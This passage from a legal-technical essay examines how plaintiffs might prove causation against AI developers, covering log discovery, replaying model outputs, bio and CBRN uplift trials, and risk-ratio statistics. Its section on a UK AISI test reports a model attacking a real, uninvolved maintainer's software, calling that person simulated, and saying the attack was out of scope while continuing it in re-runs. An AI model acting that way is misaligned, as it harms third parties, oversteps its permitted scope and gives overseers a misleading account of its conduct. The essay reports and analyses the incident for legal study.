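The judge first compares what each side has, and denies the request if the plaintiff could already prove her claim or could not prove it even with everything the developer has. Second, the judge works out the least access that would let the plaintiff reproduce the elements of her claim, and divides its benefit to her by its risk to the developer. The access she has requested must have a ratio at least as high. Suppose this minimum is supervised runs of the preserved model, with a benefit of 10 and a risk of 2 in invented units, which gives a ratio of 5. A copy of the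 weights might have a benefit of 12 but a risk of 60, because a leak would be so damaging, which gives a ratio of 0.2. The judge would refuse the weights and allow the runs. Third, the developer may propose a substitute that serves the same purpose and does not lower the ratio.

This order of questions is sensible, but the division is less objective than it looks because the developer will supply most of the information about risk. The first part could also work against the mother. A developer could argue that access to its systems would not reveal what her daughter would have done after a better reply, so the request should fail at once. The best answer is that causation has several links, and the model is evidence for one of them.

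### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

Judges have already ruled on access to chat logs in *New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case in which newspapers and authors object to OpenAI training ChatGPT on their work. The first dispute was over whether OpenAI had to keep the logs. By June 2025, according to Cen and colleagues, the court had ordered OpenAI to retain ChatGPT's outputs, even from chats that users had deleted. OpenAI appealed on privacy grounds.

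The next dispute was over whether OpenAI had to give the chats to the plaintiffs. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and turn over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang refused to reconsider in December because the company had raised no new facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for the whole sample on 5 January 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). He also rejected the argument that this would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

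A March 2026 order is closer to what an injury plaintiff would want. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang told OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. With logs from before and after a safeguard, an expert can compare how often real users got a bad reply. The comparison is rougher than an experiment, since the model and its users may have changed over the same months.

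The plaintiffs asked the court in July 2026 to punish OpenAI, which they accuse of deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the copyright claims were still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November.

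The plaintiffs' lawyers also had trouble working inside OpenAI's systems. According to Cen and colleagues, the company provided two virtual machines, which it hosted, for searching the training data. Partway through the work, the programs and search results on one of them vanished. The newspapers blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the machine. The Times said it had spent more than 150 hours on the work. An expert who re-runs a model on the developer's computers should insist on keeping her own copy of every output.

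The mother needs far less than the newspapers did, since she can start with one user's account. The privacy objection is weak when she asks for her daughter's chats. She might also want other users' logs, to show how often the chatbot responded badly to people in similar distress. The January ruling supports that request, though a judge may well consider conversations about suicide more sensitive than those about the news.

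### How to replay a conversation

With the model and the log in hand, an expert can run the recorded conversation again. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word, and the software then picks one at random in line with those probabilities. The same conversation can therefore get a different reply each time, and a single re-run proves very little. A careful replay would go like this:

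1. Load the original weights and check their hash.
2. Restore the system prompt, the filters, the memory notes and any tools, such as web search, along with the results those tools returned at the time. Use the original sampling settings, which control how often the software picks unlikely tokens.
3. Feed in the conversation up to the reply in dispute, let the model write that reply, and repeat this many times.
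4. Change one condition, such as switching on the missing safeguard, and do the same again.
5. Mix up the replies and give them to graders who do not know which condition produced which. The graders mark each one as harmful or not under a written definition, and the expert compares the frequencies.

An expert re-running the model can easily make the mistake of turning off the randomness to get neater results. The expert will then get roughly the model's most likely reply each time, whereas the user's reply was drawn from the whole range of possible replies.

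Suppose the commuter's expert does this with the reply that told the attacker how to complete a difficult step. The figures are invented.

| Condition | Harmful replies | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 150 of 200 | 75% | 69% to 80% |
| With the safeguard | 12 of 200 | 6% | 3.5% to 10% |

A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment. The intervals here use the Wilson formula, which works better than the simplest formula for rates near 0 or 100 per cent. The gap between the two rates is 69 percentage points, with an interval of about 61 to 75, so sampling chance does not plausibly explain it.

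The intervals account only for that kind of chance, not for a wrong system prompt or graders who apply the definition loosely. They also describe a single conversation, so 200 runs of it don't measure how often the chatbot endangers users in general.

### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose the developer's expert runs the conversation 300 times and gets no harmful reply. The true rate could still be above zero. By a rule of thumb, the rule of three, its upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is three divided by the number of runs, which here is 1 per cent. If the true rate were one in a thousand, 300 runs would produce no harmful reply about 74 per cent of the time. The expert would need about 3,000 runs with no harmful reply to exclude that rate.

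A one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful reply can matter to someone who talks to a chatbot every day. If each of 500 replies carries that risk independently, the chance of at least one being harmful is about 39 per cent.

If the log contains the harmful reply but re-running the model doesn't reproduce it, either the reply was rare or the expert has failed to rebuild the original conditions, perhaps because some memory notes are missing. A rare reply can still be a but-for cause of an injury, so its rarity helps the developer more on foreseeability than on causation.

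### From the reply to the person

Replay is evidence of what the model would have written. The commuter's expert has shown that the safeguard would probably have prevented the dangerous reply, but not what the attacker would have done without that reply. He might have turned to a rival's chatbot or asked the same question again. If each attempt had an independent 6 per cent chance of producing a harmful reply, ten attempts would have given him a 46 per cent chance of getting at least one, and twelve would have raised it above 50 per cent. So the 69-point gap in replies cannot be used as the probability that the safeguard would have prevented the attack. His log may help, since it would show how he reacted when the chatbot refused other requests.

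Long conversations are even harder to re-run, because the user's recorded messages respond to what the chatbot actually wrote. Suppose the safeguard changes the chatbot's 40th reply to the daughter from agreeing with her despair to suggesting that she phone her mother. The daughter's next recorded message no longer fits. The expert can stop at that reply, or test each reply separately with the real history before it. The expert can also have a second AI model play the daughter, but then the result depends on how well the model imitates her in distress, which nobody can check.

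Testing one reply at a time is probably the most defensible choice, but it can understate a safeguard's effect. A safeguard active from the start might have redirected the conversation at the fifth reply and prevented most of the dark exchanges leading up to the 40th. A test that turns it on only at the 40th reply keeps those exchanges in the model's context, where they may make another dark reply more likely.

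### Re-running with the same randomness

A comparison of rates also doesn't show whether the safeguard would have changed the particular reply the attacker got. Suppose the rates were closer than in the earlier figures, with 120 harmful replies in 200 runs without the safeguard and 80 in 200 with it. These totals would result if the safeguard fixed 40 of the harmful replies and left the rest unchanged, but also if it fixed all 120 and made the 80 harmless ones harmful.

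Some researchers try to answer this kind of question by changing the text while keeping the random numbers the same. In one method of sampling, the software takes the logarithm of each candidate token's probability, adds a random number drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest total. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save the random numbers from the first run, alter part of the text and generate the rest again with the same numbers. A token that had the highest total by a wide margin the first time tends to be picked again unless the alteration changed its probability a good deal.

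A developer is unlikely to have saved the random numbers used to generate an ordinary chat. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) instead draw random numbers that could have produced the existing text, then use them to run an altered model. Many sets of numbers fit the same text, so the method yields a range of alternative replies. They also found that common techniques for making a targeted change to a model had considerable side effects, which is a reason to check whether an added safeguard changes only one thing.

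This method is problematic in court because it relies on an assumption that no experiment can test. Two ways of turning random numbers into words can produce harmful replies at the same rate and still differ in which of those replies a safeguard would have made harmless. It would be odd for liability to depend on which of the two an engineer happened to program.

The problem nearly disappears when the rates are far apart. Suppose the true rate of harmful replies is 75 per cent without the safeguard and 6 per cent with it. Then at most 6 of every 75 harmful replies could have stayed harmful with the safeguard on, so it must have made at least 92 per cent of them harmless, however the software uses its random numbers.

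### The UK AI Security Institute's re-runs

Something close to a replay with a changed condition took place in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge and access to the internet. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives nine in 43 for its own model, Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and described that person as simulated. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026).

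In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had had better information. They restarted the model from just before it submitted the code. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their work so far into a summary, and the researchers edited this summary to add clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved human and that the model was on the real internet. They made nine versions, with between 0 and 16 clarifications in steps of two, and ran each version 25 times. A simulator without internet access generated the responses from the outside world.

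With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. With so few runs, the 95 per cent intervals are wide, at roughly 87 to 100 per cent and 4 to 30 per cent, but they are far apart.

Suppose the attack had done damage and the maintainer had sued the testers. The maintainer could argue that they should have made clear to the model that he or she was real, but that claim would probably fail on causation, since the re-runs suggest that the model would have attacked anyway. A claim that the testers should have expressly forbidden the attack would be much stronger. But the re-runs with the prohibition also included the 16 clarifications, so they do not show what effect it would have had alone. Järviniemi and colleagues also acknowledge that a summary is not the usual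 place for such an instruction.

A defence lawyer would find other weaknesses. In all of their experiments, the researchers replaced misleading words in the model's original summary, such as "persona" and "sim", with neutral wording, so even the version with no clarifications differs from the text Mythos 5 had in July. The simulated responses are another difference, especially because models sometimes identify a situation as a possible test and behave differently as a result. Another AI model, Opus 5, did the grading and counted preparations for an attack as continuing it. These weaknesses don't undermine the research, which was about how models behave in general, but a court would want to start from the unedited record.

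The re-runs also show why it matters to preserve the exact version of a model. The researchers put ten models through the same situation, and Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never attacked. If Mythos 5 had been retired and an expert had tested Opus 5.5 instead, the expert would have concluded that the incident could hardly have happened.

Asking a model what it would have done is no substitute for running it. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 directly, with about four or more clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in the re-runs. A lawyer who shows a chatbot an old transcript and asks how it would have replied may get a similarly reassuring answer, and should give it very little weight.

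## How uplift trials are run and what they have found

A replay can establish what a model would have written to the attacker in the railway station, but not how much that would have helped him. Measuring the help requires an uplift trial, and such trials were rare until recently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic, with groups of 8 to 10 people. Researchers have since run much larger trials. Two from early 2026 seem to contradict each other, so each side in the commuter's case could cite one.

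### How the laboratory trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together stand in for making a virus.

The researchers advertised around Boston and accepted only adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone took the same four-hour course in using language models before learning which group they were in.

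An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. People who choose to use AI may be more motivated or better with computers than those who don't, and so do better for reasons unrelated to the AI. Random assignment tends to even out such differences as the groups get larger.

The control group could use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube, and could read online forums but not post questions. Firewalls blocked every known AI tool, including the AI summaries that appear above search results. The other group had all of this plus the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received the goal of each task but no instructions for reaching it, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

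Two couriers collected the finished samples under coded names and mixed samples from the different groups together, so the scoring staff did not know which participants had used AI. The participants did know, because researchers cannot hide from people whether they are using AI.

Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues kept them in their assigned groups and counted them as not having finished. This method, called intention-to-treat analysis, keeps dropouts from skewing the comparison. If frustrated AI users quit and the researchers excluded them, the remaining AI users would look more successful than the full group was.

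### What the laboratory trial found

The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio, meaning the success rate with the models divided by the rate without them, was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

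This trial leaves open whether the models helped, because the interval includes both a large reduction in success and a rate more than two and a half times as high. A developer's lawyer would probably say that it showed no uplift, which would overstate the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

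The secondary outcomes were the results on single tasks. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without. The P-value was 0.059, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gain at least this large about 6 per cent of the time, just above the conventional limit of 5 per cent. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7 per cent succeeded with models and 62.5 per cent without, and the P-value fell to 0.025.

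The second pair of figures, which a plaintiff's expert would prefer, is weaker evidence because participants chose whether to keep attending, although similar numbers left each group (13 and 12). The researchers also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes one low P-value less surprising.

Other results suggested a modest benefit. People with AI models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5 per cent.

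That last figure is the probability that models help beginners with such a task even slightly. It would be easy to misrepresent to a jury as the probability that a particular attacker would have failed without the model, which needs a separate calculation.

### The computer-based trial

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Some had up to 13 hours for the longest problem. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, and people with access did better on seven of the eight sets of problems.

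| Test | Internet only | With models | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (one coding task) | 0.167 | 0.778 | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | – |

These results are striking, but a defence expert would question them on several points. The trial was only partly randomised. The researchers randomly assigned the 47 people with scientific backgrounds who did the coding and long-form tasks. The other ten participants did all the remaining tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and alternated between working with and without models. Alternating has the advantage of comparing each person's own results with and without a model, but the scores on those tests still depend on only ten people.

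The comparison with experts is also uneven because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on the two tests where the table shows novices ahead.

Zhang and colleagues describe people with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rather than the success rates. Going from 5 to 17 per cent multiplies the success rate by about 3.4, which is called the risk ratio. The two ratios are close when success is rare but can differ widely when it is common. If a model raised success from 50 to 80 per cent, the odds ratio would be 4 and the risk ratio only 1.6. A lawyer should check which one an expert is quoting.

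### Why the two trials differ

Different models do not explain the difference in results, since participants in both trials could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others. Chance probably does not fully explain it either, because a 3.4-fold gain is above the upper limit of the pooled laboratory estimate.

The main reason is probably that the trials involved different kinds of work. Someone answering a question at a computer can copy the model's answer, and about 80 per cent of the people with models in the computer-based trial used them for direct answers to key questions. The models often scored higher alone than the people using them did. In the laboratory, participants had to carry out the advice carefully by hand, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Novices also struggled to notice when a model was wrong.

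A post from METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, illustrates the gap between test scores and laboratory results. Its author, who worked on the laboratory trial, recalls that o3 had outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet hardly any of the people who had o3 in the laboratory finished.

Long-Form Virology was the one test with no gain. The researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper. They suspect that participants therefore had to read the right source rather than search for it, and that a model helps less with reading. If so, much of the uplift on other tests may come from help with finding information. That would help a developer whose defence is that the attacker already had the right document. But only about 15 people took this test, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions,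 so the result is weak evidence.

The computer-based trial is more relevant to the commuter's case if the chatbot wrote a plan that her attacker couldn't have written, while the laboratory trial is more relevant if the hard part was practical work that he did himself.

### More recent trials

The largest recent trial comes from Amazon and is reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in invented scenarios. One group used only public tools and another had an unreleased model from the start. A third group planned without the model and then revised the plans with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

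The researchers had decided in advance to count uplift as material only if the gain was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

That before-and-after test is the closest of these to the comparison the commuter needs, between a model with a safeguard and the same model without it. But it shows only whether the uplift is below a threshold. A result below the threshold could mean that the safeguards removed nearly all the uplift, or just enough to pass.

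Gupta and colleagues also found at least one category in which the model affected new plans and revised plans in opposite directions. So it may matter whether the attacker already had a written plan before using the chatbot.

In April 2026, Anthropic described a smaller trial in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the technical document that accompanies the model's release. Biologists with PhD-level training wrote a laboratory protocol, and graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures it contained. The average was 4.3 for the 12 people who used Mythos Preview and 6.6 for the 10 who used an older model, Opus 4.6. Six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group, and nobody in the trial produced a complete protocol.

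An earlier group used a still older model, Opus 4.5, and averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group with Opus 4.6. It would be odd if the newer model were less helpful. Chance could explain the result with groups this small, and so could the timetable, because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours of work over four days while the others had three. An expert who compares results from separate trials can easily mistake the effect of chance or a different timetable for a difference between models.

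The model working alone averaged 4.0 failures over five runs, about the same as the people using it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers always report scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. In a lawsuit, a high score for the AI alone would weaken the argument that the attacker succeeded mainly through their own skill.

Evidence from outside weapons research is limited. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, with or without an AI agent. The agent produced a statistically significant benefit, but five people are too few to represent researchers in general.

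*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed beginners in capture-the-flag contests, where players break into practice systems. It reports that AI lowered the barrier to getting started. The study is about how people learn, so a court could not use it to estimate how many more of them could break into a real company.

The mother's case needs a different kind of experiment, one that measures whether a chatbot changes people's decisions. The closest research is the randomised work on political persuasion that Hong and colleagues cite, but changing someone's opinion about a policy is very different from changing a decision about suicide.

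### What can distort the result

Control participants may secretly use AI. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 admitted to occasional use, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues tracked model use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. Such cheating usually makes uplift look smaller. In the invented trial used earlier to compare baselines, 5 per cent of people succeeded with a search engine and 17 per cent with a model. If a fifth of the control group had secretly used the model and done as well as its other users, the control group's success rate would have risen to 7.4 per cent and the measured uplift would have fallen from 12 percentage points to 9.6.

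Blocking AI for the control group could make the uplift from a chatbot look larger than it is. Ordinary search engines now show AI summaries, so a control group without them has less help than a real person using a search engine would have.

The available models can also change during a trial. Participants in the laboratory trial gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few weeks, and Claude Opus 4 was added halfway through the computer-based trial. These additions made the trials more realistic, but the results apply to a changing set of products, which is a serious weakness if the lawsuit concerns one version of one chatbot.

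Pay is a weak substitute for an attacker's motive. Most participants on the written tasks in the computer-based trial earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. The researchers point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist. It is hard to say which side in a lawsuit this favours, because a determined attacker might get more out of a model than a bored participant would, or might succeed without the model.

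A trial's results also depend on how skilled its participants are at using AI. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. An attacker who had used chatbots every day for years might have got more out of the models than these participants did.

The hardest problem to fix is that the task tested differs from the harm itself. The laboratory trial left out getting the materials and setting up a laboratory, and nobody carried out the plans in Amazon's trial, so the experts were guessing whether they would work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives some idea of how much this matters. Its forecasters thought that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Although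 this is only opinion, a lawyer who presents uplift on a stand-in task as uplift in real attacks should expect the objection that the two are different.

### The model tested and the product sold

The models in the laboratory trial did not have safety classifiers, which are separate programs that check messages and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also tested a version of Mythos Preview without its usual refusals. Testing without these safeguards makes sense for researchers who want to know the most a model could do. But an ordinary customer would have used a different product, so these trials do not measure the uplift from the products the companies sold.

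Companies now make this distinction when they release models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable, which is for general use, has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. An uplift figure for Mythos could therefore overstate how much Fable helped an attacker.

How much a trial without safeguards overstates uplift depends on how well the safeguards work. In the computer-based trial, where the models did have safeguards, about 90 per cent of the people using the models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. If those on the attacker's chatbot were that weak, a trial without safeguards may be a fair approximation.

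A trial of a model without safeguards can be good evidence for its developer, because people who get no real help from the unprotected model are unlikely to get more from the protected one. The developer would need a precise result, though, and the laboratory trial's interval is far too wide.

### Whether to describe or to test

Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should test hypotheses at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The researchers randomly gave five of ten inexperienced employees ChatGPT and the internet, and the other five only the internet. Everyone had two attempts at a routine bacterial experiment. Four of the five with ChatGPT completed the steps, compared with three of the five without. A final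 chemical test confirmed the intended product for three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other.

The researchers concluded that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They also say that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They prefer a detailed record of where people go wrong and how they use the AI. For example, an early version of ChatGPT that they tried kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

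*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Its 33 guidelines ask researchers to name one primary outcome in advance, recruit enough people to detect a realistic effect, analyse people by the group they were assigned to, and keep the model version fixed. For new claims about what AI causes, the guidelines require a P-value below 0.005, a tenth of the usual 0.05. A trial with five people in each group could not meet that threshold, because even if all five people with AI succeeded and all five without it failed, the P-value on a standard two-sided test would be about 0.008.

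The two sides partly agree. The guidelines also advise researchers not to treat P-values as pass or fail, and they recommend using chat logs, recordings and interviews to explain how an effect came about. The two sides disagree about whether a study without statistical power can support a claim about cause.

For a lawsuit, the guidelines' argument is stronger. Variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them, because random assignment balances large groups well. A court, unlike a regulator, also needs a yes-or-no answer. Without a statistical test, a plaintiff's lawyer could tell jurors that ChatGPT raised success from 60 to 80 per cent at Los Alamos. But each group had only five people, and with seven successes in total, chance alone would put at least four in the ChatGPT group half the time. The staff also helped people who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the uplift.

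The descriptive record is still valuable to a plaintiff, who has to connect the average result to one person and can't do that with a success rate alone. If most volunteers without the model failed at a particular step, and the attacker's log shows the chatbot guiding him through that step, the two pieces of evidence support each other.

### What a trial for a lawsuit would have to match

None of the published trials was designed around a particular victim, so a plaintiff with enough money might commission one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating a result, which requires specifying the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the alternative it is compared with, and the period. For the commuter, the finding might be that, among people with the attacker's level of skill attempting a harmless version of the step he needed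 help with, access to the chatbot as released raised the success rate by nine percentage points over two weeks, compared with the same chatbot plus the missing safeguard. If she cannot fill in every part truthfully, the developer's expert will say the trial is about a different case.

The trial should use the exact version of the model that the attacker used, with the same system prompt, filters and tools. This is harder to arrange for a trial than for a replay. An expert can re-run one conversation in a supervised session, but a trial needs many people to use an old model for days, possibly on the developer's own computers.

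The volunteers should resemble the attacker in education, practical experience and familiarity with AI. It would be a poor match to use undergraduates to represent a trained chemist, or PhD biologists to represent a man who left school at 16. Researchers can't recruit people who intend to kill, but they can approximate an attacker's motivation by paying volunteers for success, and they can give them as much time as the attacker had. They could also measure skill before the trial and report whether the effect differs between weaker and stronger participants.

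The task should isolate the step in dispute and must be hard enough that most people fail without the model. Romero-Severson and colleagues found their own task too easy, because most of the control group completed it, which left little room for improvement. The laboratory trial's task was too hard, so a small pilot study to check the difficulty is worth the money.

The baseline for the commuter's claim is the chatbot with the safeguard, and volunteers who get a refusal should be free to switch to a competitor's chatbot.

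Such a trial would also have to be large. With 100 people per group, the 95 per cent interval for the invented trial's nine-point gap runs from about zero to 18 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of nine points, the researchers would need about 210 people per group at the usual threshold, and about 350 at the stricter one in the guidelines.

Nobody can fully recreate the period of the attack. By the time of the trial, the internet will contain newer articles, better search tools and perhaps news reports about the attack. Researchers can block later models and filter out recent pages, but they can't restore everything the attacker could have found that week. They also can't recruit people who know only as much about AI as people did then.

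## From a group result to the probability of causation in one case

Suppose the commuter's expert has a well-run trial in which people with the chatbot succeeded more often than people without it. The commuter must still prove causation in the case of one man who was not in the trial. Courts have faced this problem in toxic-tort cases, where a plaintiff says that a drug or chemical made her ill and the best evidence is a study of other people.

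*Differential Etiology* (Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, 2021) describes the three steps an expert in such a case usually takes. The expert confirms what illness the plaintiff has, shows that the substance can cause it, and then tries to rule out the other plausible causes. Lawyers invented this method, and no body of science exists for the last step.

Sometimes that doesn't matter. If a man with two healthy legs breaks one in a car crash, nobody needs statistics to tell that the crash broke it. But a woman who developed diabetes after taking a cholesterol drug may also be overweight and have a diabetic parent. The expert then has little evidence beyond the group studies showing that the drug can cause diabetes. The case of the attacker in the railway station is more like hers, because he could have learned what he needed in several ways.

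### The attributable fraction and the doubling of risk

Suppose 30 of 1,000 people who took a drug fell ill, compared with 10 of 1,000 similar people who did not take it, a risk ratio of 3. About 10 of the 30 would presumably have fallen ill anyway, which leaves 20 excess cases. The attributable fraction is the share of cases among exposed people that are excess, here 20 out of 30, or two thirds.

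If p1 is the rate with exposure and p0 the rate without it, the fraction of exposed cases that are excess is (p1 − p0)/p1. This equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio, p1/p0. A risk ratio of 2 gives a fraction of one half. If a plaintiff is a typical member of the exposed group and the ratio is above 2, it seems more likely than not that she is one of the excess cases. "More likely than not" is the civil standard of proof, and many lawyers treat a risk ratio above 2 as equivalent to meeting it.

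Courts have often been receptive to this argument. In 1995, when the *Daubert* litigation over the drug Bendectin returned to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Judge Kozinski argued that a ratio below 2 suggests the drug probably did not cause the plaintiff's injury. The Texas Supreme Court accepted the reasoning behind the threshold in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997). In *Merck v. Garza* (2011), about the painkiller Vioxx, the same court went further and made a doubled risk a condition for admitting the evidence. Sanders and colleagues call that the most extreme version of the rule. They also list a California appeals court as receptive to the basic argument in talcum powder cases from 2019. That court's view is relevant to the chatbot suits in San Francisco.

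Other courts have refused to treat a ratio of 2 as a strict cutoff. In radiation claims over the Hanford nuclear site (2002), the Ninth Circuit itself said that a claim should not fail because the plaintiff's dose was a fraction of a unit below the dose that doubles the risk. A New Jersey appeals court took a similar view in *Grassis v. Johns-Manville* (1991). Some courts let a plaintiff with a lower ratio make up the difference with other evidence. According to Sanders and colleagues, only a few courts have made the threshold an absolute test.

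The rule is much safer for inferring causation from a ratio above 2 than for ruling it out from a ratio below 2. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, concludes that a ratio above 2 can prove causation if there is no sign that the plaintiff is atypical. A ratio below 2 does not by itself settle whether causation is more likely than not.

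### Cases that the excess fraction misses

The epidemiologists Greenland and Robins explain one reason for this. They distinguish an excess case, which would not have occurred without the exposure, from an etiologic case, in which the exposure contributed to the illness. Every excess case is etiologic, but some etiologic cases are not excess cases, because the person would have fallen ill anyway, perhaps later. The difference in cases between the exposed and unexposed groups measures only the excess cases.

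*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates the gap between a group result and causation in one case with two people exposed to a hazard and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies during the study, and that person's twin dies later, but before the study ends. Both people in the other pair survive the study. Each group has one death, so the risk ratio is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero, even though the exposure caused the only death in the exposed group by bringing it forward.

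This matters a good deal to the mother because, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts count an exposure as a cause if the event would otherwise have happened later. Everyone dies eventually, so causing a death always means bringing it forward. A study that followed chatbot users for ten years and only counted deaths would not show that a suicide came in the first year instead of the ninth.

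It matters less to the commuter. In the laboratory trial described earlier, Hong and colleagues found that people with AI models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, a difference missed by counting only who had finished by the last day. But she would have to persuade a court that it is legally relevant that the attack would otherwise have happened a few days later, and the old case of the speeding streetcar is against her.

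Lawyers who favour the threshold are not persuaded. Tortini's *Broadbent on the Relative Risk > 2 Argument*, a legal blog post, calls it perplexing to say that a ratio below 2 does not disprove causation. Greenland and Robins have the stronger mathematical argument, but in practice it shows only that the true probability may be higher than the fraction, and the plaintiff has to prove that it is.

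### Bounds from a randomised trial

The probability of causation is the chance that an outcome which followed exposure would not have occurred without it. No experiment can measure it directly, because nobody can watch the same person both use the chatbot and not use it. A trial can still set limits. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, give them as follows, where p1 is now the success rate with the model and p0 the rate without it:

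- lower bound: max(0, (p1 − p0)/p1)
- upper bound: min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

In the computer-based biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, for example, accuracy was about 17 per cent with models and 5 per cent without. Suppose 17 of 100 attempts with a model succeed, and about 5 of the same 100 would have succeeded without one. If all 5 are among the 17, the other 12 needed the model, and 12/17 is about 0.71. But the 5 might all be among the attempts that failed with the model, because its answers misled people who would otherwise have succeeded. All 17 successes would then be due to the model. So the probability of causation lies between about 0.71 and 1.

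The lower bound is again the attributable fraction, which is why Tian and Pearl describe the courts' doubling rule as a conservative reading of "more probable than not". The bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or assumptions.

The table applies the formulas to results from the earlier sections. The last two rows use the invented trial of the defendant's chatbot.

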